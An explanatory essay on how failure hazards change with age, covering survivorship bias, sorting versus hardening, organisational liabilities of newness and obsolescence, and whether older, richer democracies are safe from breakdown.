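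About half of the ventures ended during the study. The hazard fell from 3.1% a month at the start to about 1.5% by the fortieth month, though the article elsewhere gives the highest rate as 2.6%. In an earlier study of firms on a Munich business register, the hazard peaked at 1.8% a month. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the two countries, but missing the first failures would also have lowered the peak in the register data.

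The survey excluded businesses that had already had positive cash flow for more than six months of the previous year, about a fifth of those otherwise eligible. The older ventures in the sample were therefore ones that had not yet succeeded, which probably makes the hazard at later ages look too high. The true fall in hazard may therefore be steeper than the published one.

### Studying only the survivors

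Survivorship bias is a more extreme problem than left truncation. *Survivorship Bias*, part of an online guide to data analysis, gives the example of explaining business success by studying only companies that are still in business. Left-truncated records miss the early failures but include later ones, so a delayed-entry analysis can still estimate a hazard rate. No method can estimate one from a sample of survivors only, because it contains no failures.

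Such a sample also hides any traits the failures shared with the survivors. Even if most of the 418 arrangements left in the cohort at year 20 had a written charter, that would not show whether charters help, because the 582 that ended might have had charters just as often.

Leaving out the survivors causes the opposite error. *Tricked by Truncation*, a study of statistical models of how new products spread, shows that if researchers drop every case in which the event has not yet happened, the hazard will seem to rise with time. Suppose that rules have a constant hazard of 5% a year, and that a historian records only those repealed within twenty years. Among the recorded rules, the hazard is about 8% a year at the start, 13% at year 10 and over 100% at year 19, because all of them have to end by year 20.

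### One curve, two explanations

Yang and Aldrich's data include the early failures, but the falling hazard could still mean either that ventures grow sturdier as they find customers and settle into routines, or that each venture's hazard stays constant and the weak ones fail first. Under the second explanation, the gamma formula gives a fall from 3.1% a month at the start to 1.5% by month 40 if v is about 0.86, so that the standard deviation of the hazards is a little smaller than their mean. That much variation is unremarkable in a group that includes both serious businesses and projects whose founders soon lose interest.

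The two explanations can fit the data equally well at every age. If 1,000 identical ventures each had a hazard that declined exactly according to the formula, their survival curve would be the same as that of 1,000 ventures whose hazards differ but stay constant. Vaupel and Yashin note that one can always read a cohort's survival curve as that of a population of identical individuals. Statisticians call this an identification problem. A larger sample would trace the curve more precisely, but researchers need a different kind of information to choose between the explanations.

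### Telling hardening from sorting

Economists have studied this problem for decades because people who have been unemployed longer are less likely to find work. Unemployment may itself reduce their chances, through lost skills, contacts or employers' trust. Or the most employable people may find work first, leaving those whose chances were lower from the start.

One approach is to observe the same person repeatedly. In *Duration Dependence and Job Search over the Spell*, Cederlöf and Roman (2025) used 2.4 million mandatory monthly reports in which Swedish job seekers listed their applications and interviews. Across everyone still unemployed, the chance of getting an interview fell by about 6% a month. Within a single person's period of unemployment, it fell by less than 1% a month. Cederlöf and Roman attribute only 10–14% of the decline to time out of work and the rest to sorting, in which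 people with better prospects leave unemployment sooner.

The method works for interviews because a person can have many of them while still unemployed. A law can be repealed only once, but opponents can try to repeal it many times, so a researcher could compare the votes against the same law at different ages. The votes would need to be held at regular intervals or for reasons unrelated to the law's prospects, but opponents often call a vote when they expect to win.

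Researchers can also compare repeated spells, such as a country's successive constitutions. *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity* (Bhagia, 2023) points out that this assumes an individual's unobserved traits stay the same from one spell to the next. That is doubtful for constitutions, because the people who draft the second know how the first one failed. A constitution that has never ended also has no second spell, so the method leaves out the most durable cases. Even for job seekers, *Estimating Duration Dependence in Job Search* (2025) got mixed results when it tested within-person comparisons on a calibrated model, although they captured the trend in the number of applications well.

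Another option is to measure the differences between individuals and compare like with like. If a researcher could label each arrangement in the two-group cohort as fragile or sturdy, they would see a flat hazard within each group, and the apparent effect of age would vanish. Ruef (2002) suggests in *Unpacking the Liability of Aging* that the apparent effects of age on companies' failure rates may likewise shrink or disappear once a study measures the companies' resources, their resistance to change and what their founders did. Ruef assembled data on 766 firms to explore this.

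The measurements have to cover most of what matters, since any difference left out will keep producing a false effect of age. Adjusting for traits that ventures acquire later, rather than traits fixed at the start, can also hide a real effect of age. Yang and Aldrich found that ventures that had retained an accountant had a hazard about 30% lower than those that had not. Hiring an accountant may make a venture sturdier, or founders may hire accountants once a venture looks promising. If hiring one makes ventures sturdier, adjusting for it removes part of the hardening that the researcher wants to detect.

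Sometimes researchers can inspect the survivors directly. In Vaupel and Yashin's example, the price of tomatoes at a market falls through the day because customers buy the best ones first. An anthropologist supposes that the tomatoes spoil quickly, but examines a few and finds that they hardly change from one day to the next. Researchers could similarly examine a law at several ages, recording how many people depend on it, how many votes a repeal would take and what it would cost to replace. They would need measures known to predict reversal, and somebody would have to take the early measurements before it was clear which laws would last.

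Bhagia used a natural experiment based on how much warning American workers had before losing their jobs. Some got more than two months' notice and others one to two months. In the first 12 weeks, the rate of leaving unemployment was seven percentage points higher for workers with long notice, mainly because more of them went straight into another job. After that, it was lower than for workers with short notice. If all workers were alike, the early departures would not have affected the later rates. The reversal suggests that the workers who left early were more employable.

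Bhagia estimates from the size of the gap that sorting caused a quarter of the fall in the rate of leaving unemployment over the first five months. After that, an individual's chance of leaving rose until benefits ran out and then stayed level, while the average for those still unemployed kept falling. The method assumes that, after adjustment for measured traits, the length of notice is unrelated to how employable a worker is. It also assumes that notice doesn't directly affect the chance of finding work months later.

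A burst of early repeals could play the same role for laws. Suppose a hostile government triples every hazard in the two-group cohort for the first two years and then leaves office. The surviving laws would then have an average hazard of 5.6%, compared with 8.7% in a similar place without such a government. If all the laws had the same hazard to begin with, the two averages would be equal. The comparison would fail if the hostile government changed the surviving laws themselves, for instance by provoking their supporters to rally behind them.

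Bhagia and the Swedish study reach quite different estimates of how much sorting matters. They do not contradict each other, since they cover different countries and events. But unemployment is among the most closely studied cases, with very large samples, while studies of regimes or constitutions usually have a few hundred cases at most and seldom have anything like a layoff notice. In such studies, a falling hazard alone is weak evidence that any single regime or constitution has become harder to remove.

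### What ten years of protection achieves

Ten years of protection won't make a fragile rule with a constant hazard harder to remove afterwards. Protecting a whole set of rules also prevents sorting, because the fragile ones stay in the set. A legislature might see that the two-group cohort's average hazard is 3.5% at year 10 and shield all its new rules for a decade, expecting the same hazard at the end. But all 1,000 rules would still be there when the protection expired, with an average hazard of 10.5%, three times what the legislature expected.

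Sorting can also make a successful policy look like a failure. Suppose a requirement for a larger majority cuts the hazard of fragile rules from 20% to 15% and does nothing for sturdy ones. After ten years, 564 of the 1,000 rules remain, compared with 520 without the requirement. Yet the average hazard is slightly higher among the protected survivors, at 3.8% compared with 3.5%, because they include more of the fragile rules. Vaupel and Yashin warn that even a randomised trial can mislead in this way, because a treatment that changes who survives makes initially similar groups differ. Comparing the number of surviving rules is safer.

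Opponents of a rule should act early if its own hazard falls with age, because each year of delay makes it harder to repeal. If the hazard curve falls only because of sorting, a rule that they could have repealed in its first year is no harder to repeal in its twentieth.

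## Why organisations fail when young, in adolescence or in old age

Sorting can lower a population's average hazard without changing any of its members. To show that individual organisations become more durable, researchers need a mechanism that acts on each one as it ages. Sociologists have proposed several such mechanisms, and others that would make old organisations more likely to fail. *Firm strategy and age dependence* (Henderson, 1999) describes three patterns. Under a liability of newness, the failure rate falls steadily with age. Under a liability of adolescence, it is low at first, rises to a peak and then falls. Under a liability of obsolescence, it rises with age because organisations change more slowly than their surroundings. Other researchers add a liability of senescence, in which an organisation's own accumulated rules and commitments weaken it.

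### Unlearned roles and missing clients

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe coined the phrase "liability of newness" in a 1965 essay, *Social structure and organizations* (reprinted in 2000). He defined an organisation as a group that operates continuously for a fairly specific purpose. This includes armies and political parties but excludes families, ethnic groups and candidates' campaign committees. The theory therefore applies more directly to a regulatory agency than to the law it enforces.

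Stinchcombe's first reason for early failure is that people in a new organisation have to learn their roles. *Liability of Newness*, an article that summarises the argument, attributes the high early death rate to this lack of experience and quotes Stinchcombe's remark that the problem is worst in new types of organisation. A new bank branch can hire experienced tellers and loan officers, but the first employees of an agency with no predecessor have to work out who decides what, and they make mistakes as they do.

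The second reason is that the founders, staff and suppliers are often strangers to one another and don't yet know whom they can rely on. The third is that clients already have ties to older competitors. Singh and Lumsden's (1990) review of the field, *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, describes the failure to win business from an established competitor as one of the main causes of death among new organisations.

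All three problems should ease with time for each organisation individually, so this is a claim about true age dependence.

The monthly hazard halved over about forty months in the survey of American start-ups described in the previous section, which also gives some evidence on why it fell. Yang and Aldrich compared what founders had at the start with what they did later to raise money, set up routines and make the venture visible to outsiders. Only a few of the starting conditions lowered the risk of failure, while the later activities lowered it substantially. The average venture received about $33,000 in its first year and $62,000 after that. The results held when Yang and Aldrich controlled for whether the venture had revenue and whether revenue exceeded expenses.

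This pattern fits Stinchcombe's account, in which an organisation becomes safer by building what it lacked at the start. One starting condition, the founders' experience in the same industry, did correlate with survival, as one would expect if unlearned roles are dangerous. But as with hiring an accountant, founders may do more for ventures that already look promising, and controlling for revenue can't fully rule that out.

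Freeman, Carroll and Hannan (1983) ran an influential early test on three populations: national labour unions, semiconductor manufacturers and newspaper publishers. They estimated how the death rate changed with age, and distinguished organisations that dissolved from those that disappeared in a merger. They found a liability of newness in all three, though its form depended on the kind of death.

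In 1990, Singh and Lumsden judged that most of the evidence supported the liability of newness. They also warned that the age pattern can change when researchers control for other measured characteristics, and that unmeasured differences between organisations could explain the falling death rates. Michael Hannan had included unmeasured differences in a 1988 model and still found that the death rate fell with age. This gives the liability of newness some support, though the result depends on the distribution assumed for those differences.

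### Why reliable organisations are hard to change

Hannan and Freeman (1984) proposed another reason for the death rate to fall. Singh and Lumsden set out the argument in steps.

In modern societies, the organisations that survive tend to be reliable and accountable. A reliable organisation delivers much the same quality every time, and an accountable one can explain how it reached its decisions. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) observe that the pressure for accountability is especially strong when a product or service carries serious risk. People want a licensed doctor to treat the sick by accepted procedures, and may care less about whether the patient recovers completely.

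To be reliable and accountable, an organisation has to keep the same roles and procedures from day to day, even as members come and go. This becomes easier with age, as members learn their jobs, newcomers absorb the routines and outsiders come to accept the organisation and depend on it. But these established routines are also hard to change. Hannan and Freeman call this resistance structural inertia, and conclude that organisations become more inert and less likely to die as they get older.

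In this theory, which also relies on selection, each organisation's structure becomes more reproducible over time, so its own hazard should fall. This differs from the sorting of fragile and sturdy rules in the previous section, where each rule's hazard stayed constant.

The theory also implies that an old organisation is safe only as long as its routines remain useful. A hospital that has spent forty years perfecting one treatment provides it very reliably, but will struggle if a drug makes the treatment unnecessary. Perfecting routines therefore reduces the risk of failure in stable conditions but increases it when conditions change.

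### What a major change does to the clock

If an organisation's safety comes from routines that people have learned, replacing those routines should make it vulnerable again. Hannan and Freeman expected this from changes to an organisation's core, such as its mission or basic technology, and much less from changes at the periphery.

In *Resetting the Clock*, Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett (1993) studied the effects of change in 1,011 Finnish newspaper organisations over 193 years. The hazard of failure rose immediately after a change and then declined over time. A newspaper that had just changed was also more likely to make another change of the same type, though this effect faded too. The consequences of a change depended on when in its life the organisation made it.

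On this evidence, a sixty-year-old organisation that rebuilt its core operations last year may now have a risk of failure closer to that of a young organisation. Forecasters therefore have an important reason to consider the date of the last rebuild as well as the organisation's age.

A major reform is sometimes worth the risk even though it raises the hazard at first. Suppose an organisation has a constant hazard of 4% a year. A reform would raise the hazard to 10%, after which it would fall in a straight line to 2% over ten years and stay there. Over those ten years the cumulative hazard would be 0.6 with the reform and 0.4 without it, so the reform would cut the chance of surviving the decade from 67% to 55%. The chances of survival with and without reform would be equal at year 20, and after that the reformed organisation would be more likely to have survived. If the environment were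 changing fast enough for the hazard without reform to keep rising, the chances would become equal sooner.

Studies of other populations gave mixed results. Zucker (1987) and Haveman (1992), for example, did not find that change generally increased mortality. One explanation is that reorganising disrupts work and relationships, which raises the risk of failure, but the new structure may suit current conditions better or worse than the old one. A well-chosen reform can therefore lower the overall hazard despite the disruption, and a study that lumps good and bad reforms together may find no effect.

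### Starting resources and the adolescent peak

New organisations often begin with money, equipment and goodwill, which can keep them going for a while even if they perform badly. Fichman and Levinthal (1991) and Brüderl and Schüssler (1990) argued that these resources create a honeymoon period with a low risk of failure. The risk then rises as the resources run out, and falls again once the organisations that could not support themselves have failed.

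Founders and funders may also wait before closing a new organisation, which is reasonable because a few bad months are weak evidence of its prospects. After a year or two the evidence is clearer, and closures cluster around that age.

A simple example shows how the peak arises. Half of a group of new organisations cover their costs from the start. The other half lose $3,000 a month and have starting funds spread evenly between $18,000 and $54,000. None fails in the first six months. Between months 6 and 18 the loss-making ones run out of money, and the hazard for the whole group climbs from about 4% a month to 8%. After month 18 it drops to zero, although no organisation has become better or worse at its work. Singh and Lumsden similarly describe the model of starting endowments as a special case of unobserved differences.

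Brüderl and Schüssler found such a peak in the Munich register data, while Yang and Aldrich found in their survey that the hazard was highest at the very beginning. They agree that the hazard declines in the long run and disagree only about the first months.

Both findings could be correct, because registers miss the earliest failures and founders who do register have often just raised the money to open. Failure rates measured from registration would then start low, even though the riskiest period was already over. An organisation of any age that has recently raised funds or received a multi-year grant may likewise be safe for a while, and its risk may rise as the money runs down.

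A founder's skills are also a starting resource. In *Organizational Mortality of Small Firms*, Preisendörfer and Voss (1990) used business registrations and closures in Munich and Upper Bavaria between 1980 and 1984 to study how a firm's survival depended on its founder. They expected the risk of closure to be lowest for founders in the middle age groups. Young founders have had less time to acquire skills, while the oldest may have outdated skills and have fewer working years left to recover an investment in the firm. The data supported this prediction, though Preisendörfer and Voss caution that other processes could have produced the same pattern. In a small firm that depends on one person, the owner's ageing may explain some of the apparent effect of the firm's age.

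### Outdated designs and accumulated rules

Obsolescence and senescence both make the hazard rise with age. Under obsolescence, technology, law or public taste changes while the organisation stays much as it was, though it may be getting better at its original task. Sorenson and Stuart (2000) argued that firms grow more competent as they specialise, but that this specialisation leaves them more exposed to new kinds of shock. Senescence arises inside the organisation and could occur even if nothing outside changed. Each new approval step or promise to a supplier may be sensible when adopted, but together they make the organisation slower and more expensive to reorganise.

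One could distinguish obsolescence from senescence by setting up a new organisation today with the same design as an old one. The new organisation would share the old one's problem if the cause were obsolescence, but not if it were senescence, because it would start without the accumulated burden.

Removing old rules may help with senescence, but it does nothing for an organisation whose service nobody needs any more. That organisation would have to change its core and accept the extra risk of doing so.

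How quickly a design becomes outdated also depends on the kind of change it faces. Singh and Lumsden describe a theory that Freeman and Hannan (1983) tested on restaurants. When conditions fluctuate often and briefly, specialists should survive better than generalists because they can wait out the bad periods. When changes are large and long-lasting, generalists should do better. Specialisation alone is therefore not enough to predict a rising hazard, and a specialised organisation is most exposed when demand for its speciality can disappear for years.

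### Two clocks in American communes

Old organisations usually have old designs, so it is hard to tell whether their own age or the age of their design makes them fail. *Paradise Lost* (Kitts, 2009) separates the two using American communes between 1609 and 1965. Communes often copied a template, a general design that other communes had used before. A commune founded in 1850 on a template from 1800 was new, but its design was fifty years old. Comparing it with a commune founded in 1850 on a new template shows the effect of the template's age, and comparing it with an older commune on the same template shows the effect of the commune's own age.

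Kitts tested four processes together. Two, maturation and senescence, depend on a commune's own age. The other two, legitimation and obsolescence, depend on the age of the template it follows. Through legitimation, a template becomes more familiar and accepted.

| Process | What is ageing | Effect on the hazard | Support in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturation | The commune | Lowers it | Strong |
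| Senescence | The commune | Raises it | Strong |
| Legitimation | The template | Lowers it | Strong |
| Obsolescence | The template | Raises it | Weaker |

Kitts also found weaker evidence that drift in the wider environment made obsolescence worse.

Maturation and senescence can both affect the same organisation because they work at different speeds. Suppose that inexperience adds 20 percentage points to a commune's yearly hazard at the start and that this effect halves every three years, while accumulated commitments add 0.3 points for each year of age. The total hazard falls from 20% to a low of about 5% around year 12, then climbs to 9% by year 30. A researcher could therefore find that hazard falls or rises with age, depending on whether the communes studied were young or old.

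Sorting would push the average hazard down, so the true increase in a single commune's hazard during senescence is probably larger than the one in the data. But sorting could also account for part of the apparent maturation, since communes differed greatly in religion, leadership and land ownership.

Records of communes are also poor. Tim Miller, who writes about communal groups, notes that founding dates are available for many communities but dissolution dates are much harder to find. Many communes fade away, and by the time anyone notices, nobody knows when they ended. If a commune's end is recorded too late, it seems more durable than it was. Miller estimates that the average American community lasted years, certainly not decades, with long-lived groups such as the Shakers and Hutterites as rare exceptions.

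Miller also suggests that communes might weaken with age because the founders' children are often not interested in keeping the community going. A commune that settled its work routines and property disputes long ago may then face a new danger when the founding generation is gone. Organisations that recruit adults from outside are less exposed to this problem, so the communes' late rise in risk may not apply to companies or government agencies.

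### Listed companies and a nearly level hazard

The largest of these studies, *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015), examined 26,561 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It concluded that the hazard was approximately constant with age and that about half of the companies disappeared within a decade, whatever their line of business.

Daepp and colleagues used unusual definitions. They counted a company as "born" in the year it first reported sales in Compustat, a financial database, and as "dead" when it stopped reporting them. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused only 8%. Many companies that disappeared in a merger carried on as part of another firm. When the researchers analysed mergers separately from other deaths, both had a nearly constant hazard, at slightly different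 levels.

A listed company has usually existed for years before it first appears in the database, and it has often just raised a large sum from investors. Most companies with the problems Stinchcombe described, such as unlearned roles and a lack of clients, never reach the stock market, so the study by Daepp and colleagues provides little evidence about those problems. They did find fewer deaths in the first few years after listing than a constant hazard would predict, which fits the idea of a honeymoon after raising capital.

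The estimate also depends on the method.

| Method | Estimated half-life in years |
|---|---|
| Only companies that were born and died within the period | 7.0 |
| Curve fitted to the survival estimates, including surviving companies | 10.5 |
| Deaths divided by total years observed | 11.9 |

The first half-life is too short because it leaves out companies still alive in 2009. Daepp and colleagues acknowledge this and use the other methods to correct for it.

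They nevertheless use the first method's hazard, about 10% a year, to estimate how many companies grow very old. If the world has 100 million companies, about 4,500 would last a century at this rate and none would last two. At the third method's 5.8%, about 300,000 would last a century and 900 would last two. Very old firms are therefore weaker evidence against a constant hazard than the first calculation suggests. Neither rate could explain Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company that dated from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

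The second method's curve also departs slightly from a constant hazard. It levels off with 7.5% of companies still alive, as if a small group were immune and everyone else faced a hazard of 7.4% a year. For all surviving companies together, the implied hazard changes little in the first two decades, from 6.8% at listing to 6.3% after ten years and 5.5% after twenty, but then falls substantially, to 2.9% after forty. Daepp and colleagues note that more companies may survive extremely long than a constant hazard would predict.

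That late fall could come from sorting, true hardening or flaws in the records. Compustat's early decades contain almost no deaths, which makes companies from that period look too durable. But when the curve is fitted only to data from 1975 onwards, the hazard falls even faster, from 6.9% at listing to 3.1% after twenty years. "Approximately constant" is therefore a reasonable summary of the first decade or two after listing in the full data, but a poor basis for predictions about a company that has been listed for half a century.

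### Size and growth

Young organisations are usually small, and small organisations fail more often, so an apparent effect of age may be an effect of size. Suppose that small organisations have a hazard of 12% a year and large ones 4%, whatever their age. If 90% of one-year-old organisations are small, their average hazard is 11.2%. If only 40% of ten-year-olds are small, their average hazard is 7.2%. The average falls with age, but an organisation that stays small still has a hazard of 12% at ten.

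Freeman, Carroll and Hannan found that age still mattered after they controlled for size, and that very large organisations could face dangers of their own. Daepp and colleagues found that companies that were larger when they entered the database tended to last longer.

Whether to control for size depends on the question. A funder estimating how likely a typical ten-year-old organisation is to survive should not control for size, because organisations usually grow in that time. A funder assessing an organisation that intends to stay small should compare it with other small organisations of the same age. Controlling for size can hide a real benefit of age if organisations grow because they have learned their roles and won clients.

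According to Hannan and Freeman, large organisations have more inertia than small ones. Growth may therefore make an organisation slower to respond when its whole line of work is in decline, even if it protects the organisation from everyday setbacks.

### One model for every shape

Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos (2011) argue in *Founding Conditions, Learning, and Organizational Life Chances* that a single theory can explain all the competing patterns of failure by age. They derive these patterns from an organisation's initial performance and the intensity of competition at its founding.

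A simplified model shows how this can work. Each organisation has a single reserve that stands for its money, reputation and working relationships. As in Taleb's random walk, the reserve moves up and down at random, and the organisation fails when it reaches zero. One unit of reserve is the size of a typical yearly swing, so an organisation with a reserve of 1 could lose everything in one fairly ordinary bad year. Strong competition adds a steady loss, here 0.3 units a year.

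| Age in years | Hazard, reserve of 1, no steady loss | Hazard, reserve of 4, no steady loss | Hazard, reserve of 10, strong competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.05% | Below 0.01% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 3.1% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 5.6% |

With a small reserve, the hazard peaks within the first five months and then falls, which in yearly data looks like a liability of newness. With a moderate reserve, it peaks at about six years, as in a liability of adolescence. With a large reserve and strong competition, it rises for decades, as in obsolescence or senescence. These organisations differ only in how far from failure they start and whether they tend to move towards it, and none of them changes in character at a particular stage of life.

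Without a steady loss, doubling the starting reserve makes the peak in the hazard arrive four times as late and a quarter as high. Studies of different populations could therefore find peaks at different ages even if the same process operated in all of them. With the steady loss in this example, the hazard eventually settles at 4.5% a year.

The model also helps to reconcile an emphasis on founding conditions with Yang and Aldrich's finding that later activities matter more. In the table, the hazards for starting reserves of 1 and 4 differ greatly at age 1 but are almost the same by age 50. An organisation's starting reserve determines when its dangerous period comes. After that, its survival depends mainly on whether its reserve grows or shrinks each year.

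A model that can produce every shape is hard to refute with a survival curve alone. To test it, researchers would have to measure reserves and competition at founding, predict the shape for each group of organisations, and check the prediction against later failures. The model also leaves out learning, inertia and accumulated rules, except where they change the reserve. Organisations might fit the curve for a moderate reserve either because their money ran low after six years or because their funders had agreed not to judge them before then.

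### Predicting the shape for a new organisation

The best guide to when a new organisation is likely to fail is how long it could survive on what it already has. A charity with three months of savings and no regular donors will probably face its highest hazard at the start. An agency with guaranteed funding for five years is fairly safe until the decision on renewal, when its risk is likely to peak. The date of that decision is more useful for judging the agency's risk than the average failure rate of five-year-old agencies.

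An organisation with a new design should face a higher early risk. One that copies a familiar design can hire people who know the work, and clients and officials will understand what it is for. Kitts's results support this for communes, whose hazard fell as their template became more established. But if many organisations use the same template, a newcomer may face strong competition for money and clients. Singh and Lumsden describe the same tension in founding rates, which rise at first as a type of organisation becomes accepted, then fall as competition increases.

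Later in life, an organisation's risk depends more on how quickly its environment changes and whether it can adapt without rebuilding its core. A land registry may do the same job for a century, and reliable routines should keep making it safer. An organisation built around one technology may face a rising hazard even if it is very reliable, because a replacement for the technology could appear at any time. If it then undertakes a major reform, a forecaster should expect higher risk for several years from the date of the reform.

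Forecasts made at founding are likely to be rough, because few of the starting conditions in Yang and Aldrich's data affected survival. A better forecast would use information from the first few years, such as whether clients return, whether the organisation brings in as much money as it spends, and whether it can lose a founder without interrupting its work. Two five-year-old organisations can differ on all of these.

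## Whether older democracies are safe from breakdown

Many political scientists have thought that democracies, like organisations, are most at risk when they are young. They call a democracy consolidated once its risk of breakdown has fallen substantially and stayed low. Breakdown means that the country stops being a democracy, usually because soldiers seize power or an elected leader abolishes or rigs elections.

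Consolidation, meaning a fall in an individual democracy's hazard with age, is plausible for several reasons. Parties and courts get practice at settling disputes, politicians who lose one election learn that they can win the next, and people who live under democracy for a long time may come to prefer it.

### Age or income

Adam Przeworski and colleagues tested whether democracies become safer with age in *Democracy and Development* (2000), using data from 1950 to 1990. Once they controlled for income per head, knowing a democracy's age did little to help predict its survival. Rich democracies rarely break down, so the old ones are mostly rich. The apparent benefit of age then comes from sorting by income, since poorer democracies are more fragile and tend to fail before they grow old.

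Controlling for income, like controlling for an organisation's size, could hide a real benefit of age if a stable democracy helps its economy grow.

Kapstein and Converse found no fall in risk with age among young democracies in *Regression Results to Accompany “Why Democracies Fail”*. They chose a Weibull model because the raw rate of reversal seemed to decline over time. With controls for income, growth, limits on executive power and other conditions, the shape parameter was above 1 in all 20 regressions, which means the hazard rises with age. However, most estimates were close to 1, and only three were statistically significant. At a typical value of 1.1, doubling a democracy's age raises its hazard by about 7%.

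The date of founding mattered much more. In the main regressions, democracies that began before 1980 had about five to seven times the hazard of later ones. These results provide little evidence about democracies that have lasted half a century.

Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, found that democracies with more years of experience were less likely to break down, after controlling for income. The study used several ratings of countries, including those from the Polity project, the campaign group Freedom House and Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that surveys thousands of experts. With Freedom House's ratings, doubling a country's years of democracy was associated with about a 27% lower hazard of breakdown.

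That coefficient may not be the whole effect of age, because Treisman's model is also a Weibull, whose shape parameter captures part of any change in the hazard with age. In a country's first democratic spell, the spell's age and the country's years of democratic experience are almost the same number. For a fourth index, the coefficient implies that doubling a country's experience divides its hazard by more than a billion, which is believable only if the shape parameter offsets most of that drop. Treisman's tables omit the parameter, so the net effect of age is unclear.

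### Two kinds of democracy

Milan Svolik's *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (2008) starts from the observation that a democracy may survive because it is consolidated or because it has been lucky. Svolik studied 193 unbroken periods of democracy, of which 74 ended in a return to authoritarian rule. The other 119 had not reverted when observation stopped.

Svolik used a split-population model. A share π of democracies are consolidated and never revert. The rest are vulnerable and will all revert eventually, with S(t) as their chance of lasting beyond age t. The share of all democracies that survive beyond age t is then

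π + (1 − π)·S(t)

Nobody can observe which democracies are consolidated, so the model estimates π from the pattern of survival. A democracy that reverted must have been vulnerable, while one that still stands could be either kind, though the longer it has lasted, the less likely it is to be vulnerable. If the survival curve flattens at high ages, the estimated consolidated share is large.

Svolik estimated this share at about 42%. Half of the vulnerable democracies revert by year 13, whereas in a simple survival model, which treats every democracy as vulnerable, half revert only by year 37. The simple model averages the two groups, so it understates the danger in the early years and overstates it later.

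The estimated hazard of breakdown rises for about ten years and then falls. Svolik allowed for this with a log-logistic survival curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/m)^p), where m is the median lifetime of the vulnerable democracies. If p is above 1, their hazard rises and then falls, which a Weibull hazard cannot do.

An observer can use the model to update the probability that a particular democracy is consolidated:

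probability of being consolidated at age t = π / (π + (1 − π)·S(t))

The probability that a surviving democracy is consolidated starts at 42%. When half of the vulnerable democracies have broken down, 42 consolidated and 29 vulnerable ones remain out of every original 100, so the probability rises to 59%. With m at 13 years and p at 1.8, which makes the hazard peak between years 11 and 12, the probability is about 70% after 20 years and 90% after 50. A fifty-year-old democracy would still have about a one in ten chance of being vulnerable.

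In this basic version, no democracy switches groups, so the rise from 42% to 90% is a change only in what an observer should believe.

Svolik also found that economic development, the type of executive and the kind of authoritarian rule that came before all affected whether a democracy consolidated. Only economic recessions affected when the vulnerable democracies reverted. This fits the finding of Przeworski and colleagues that much of the apparent benefit of age comes from income.

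### The cost of assuming zero risk

In the model, consolidated democracies have no risk of breakdown, which no amount of data can establish. Suppose that 81 democracies, or 42% of Svolik's 193, were each observed for 40 years without a reversal, for a total of 3,240 democracy-years. A hazard of 0.09% a year would still produce such a record one time in twenty, and over two centuries it would end about 17% of those democracies. A risk too small to matter much in forecasting the next election can therefore matter a great deal for claims about permanence.

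The estimated number of consolidated democracies also depends on the curve chosen for the vulnerable ones. If 81 of the 119 surviving democracies are consolidated, the other 38 are vulnerable but have lasted so far. Under a curve with a longer tail, more of the 119 would count as vulnerable democracies that have been lucky, and fewer as consolidated. Few democracies are old enough to show which curve is right.

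A single breakdown can't refute the model either. A democracy that fails after 150 years is classed under the model as part of the vulnerable group, even if observers had been confident that it was consolidated. Only a large number of failures among old democracies would count against the estimates. For example, the 90% figure would be too high if far more than a tenth of fifty-year-old democracies eventually reverted.

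The basic model also does not allow a consolidated democracy to become vulnerable again. New conditions, such as a major party turning against the rules, could raise the risk for a country that was previously safe. A model in which consolidated democracies have a very low hazard instead of zero, and countries can move between the groups, would be more realistic but harder to estimate from 74 reversals.

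### Coups and takeovers by incumbents

Svolik (2015), in *Which Democracies Will Last?*, replaced the fixed groups with a change-point model, which tests for a point in a democracy's life when its risk of breakdown drops sharply and stays low. Consolidation in this model is therefore a change that a democracy undergoes as it ages, although sorting could produce a similar drop in average risk.

Svolik also separated military coups from incumbent takeovers, in which an elected leader undermines democracy from within. New democracies consolidated against coups but not against takeovers.

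One possible explanation is that an army can get used to obeying civilians over several decades, while each election may bring in a new leader who is willing to break the rules. That leader already controls the government legally and doesn't need to defeat it by force. An old democracy may have stronger courts and parties to resist a takeover, but Svolik's result suggests that these do not reliably lower the hazard with age.

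Consolidation then helps more where coups are common. Suppose takeovers have a hazard of 1.5% a year at every age, and reaching age 20 cuts the coup hazard by 90%. If the coup hazard starts at 2% a year, the total hazard falls from 3.5% to 1.7%. If it starts at 0.4%, the total falls only from 1.9% to 1.54%.

Coups have become much rarer. In the Polity data, which start in the early 1800s, Treisman attributes 44% of breakdowns to coups and 49% to takeovers by incumbents. In the Freedom House data, which start in 1972, the figures are 23% and 76%. Treisman stresses that the incumbents' share has grown mainly because coups have declined, and that incumbent takeovers are not unusually frequent by historical standards. Even so, a young democracy today has less to gain from surviving 20 years than one founded in 1950 did.

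Treisman's own regressions give some support to the idea that experience also protects against takeovers, but many of the estimates are statistically insignificant. The two studies use different models and ratings, and neither gives good grounds for treating a democracy's age as a strong defence against takeover by an elected leader.

### Rich and old democracies

Democracies that are both old and rich have a much better survival record than those that are only old. Setting aside foreign occupation, Treisman found that no democracy had failed at an income above about $26,000 per head or after more than 52 years. The richest to fail was Hungary in 2018, according to V-Dem and Freedom House ratings, and the oldest was Greece in 1915, according to Polity. About three-quarters of the breakdowns in the Polity data occurred in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had incomes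 below $10,000 per head.

Treisman used the survival models to estimate the hazard for the United States in the latest year available, which was 2018 for Polity.

| Rating | Estimated US hazard per year | Chance of breakdown in 50 years if the hazard stayed level |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | 0.04% | 2% |
| V-Dem | 0.07% | 3% |
| Freedom House | 0.6% | 26% |

By the Polity estimate, Germany in 1932 was 115 times as likely to break down as the United States in 2018. No democracy had ever failed with a hazard as low as the American one, and the closest was Greece in 1949, at 0.21%. The Freedom House figure is less reassuring, partly because it concerns the loss of "free" status, which a country can lose while many people would still call it a democracy.

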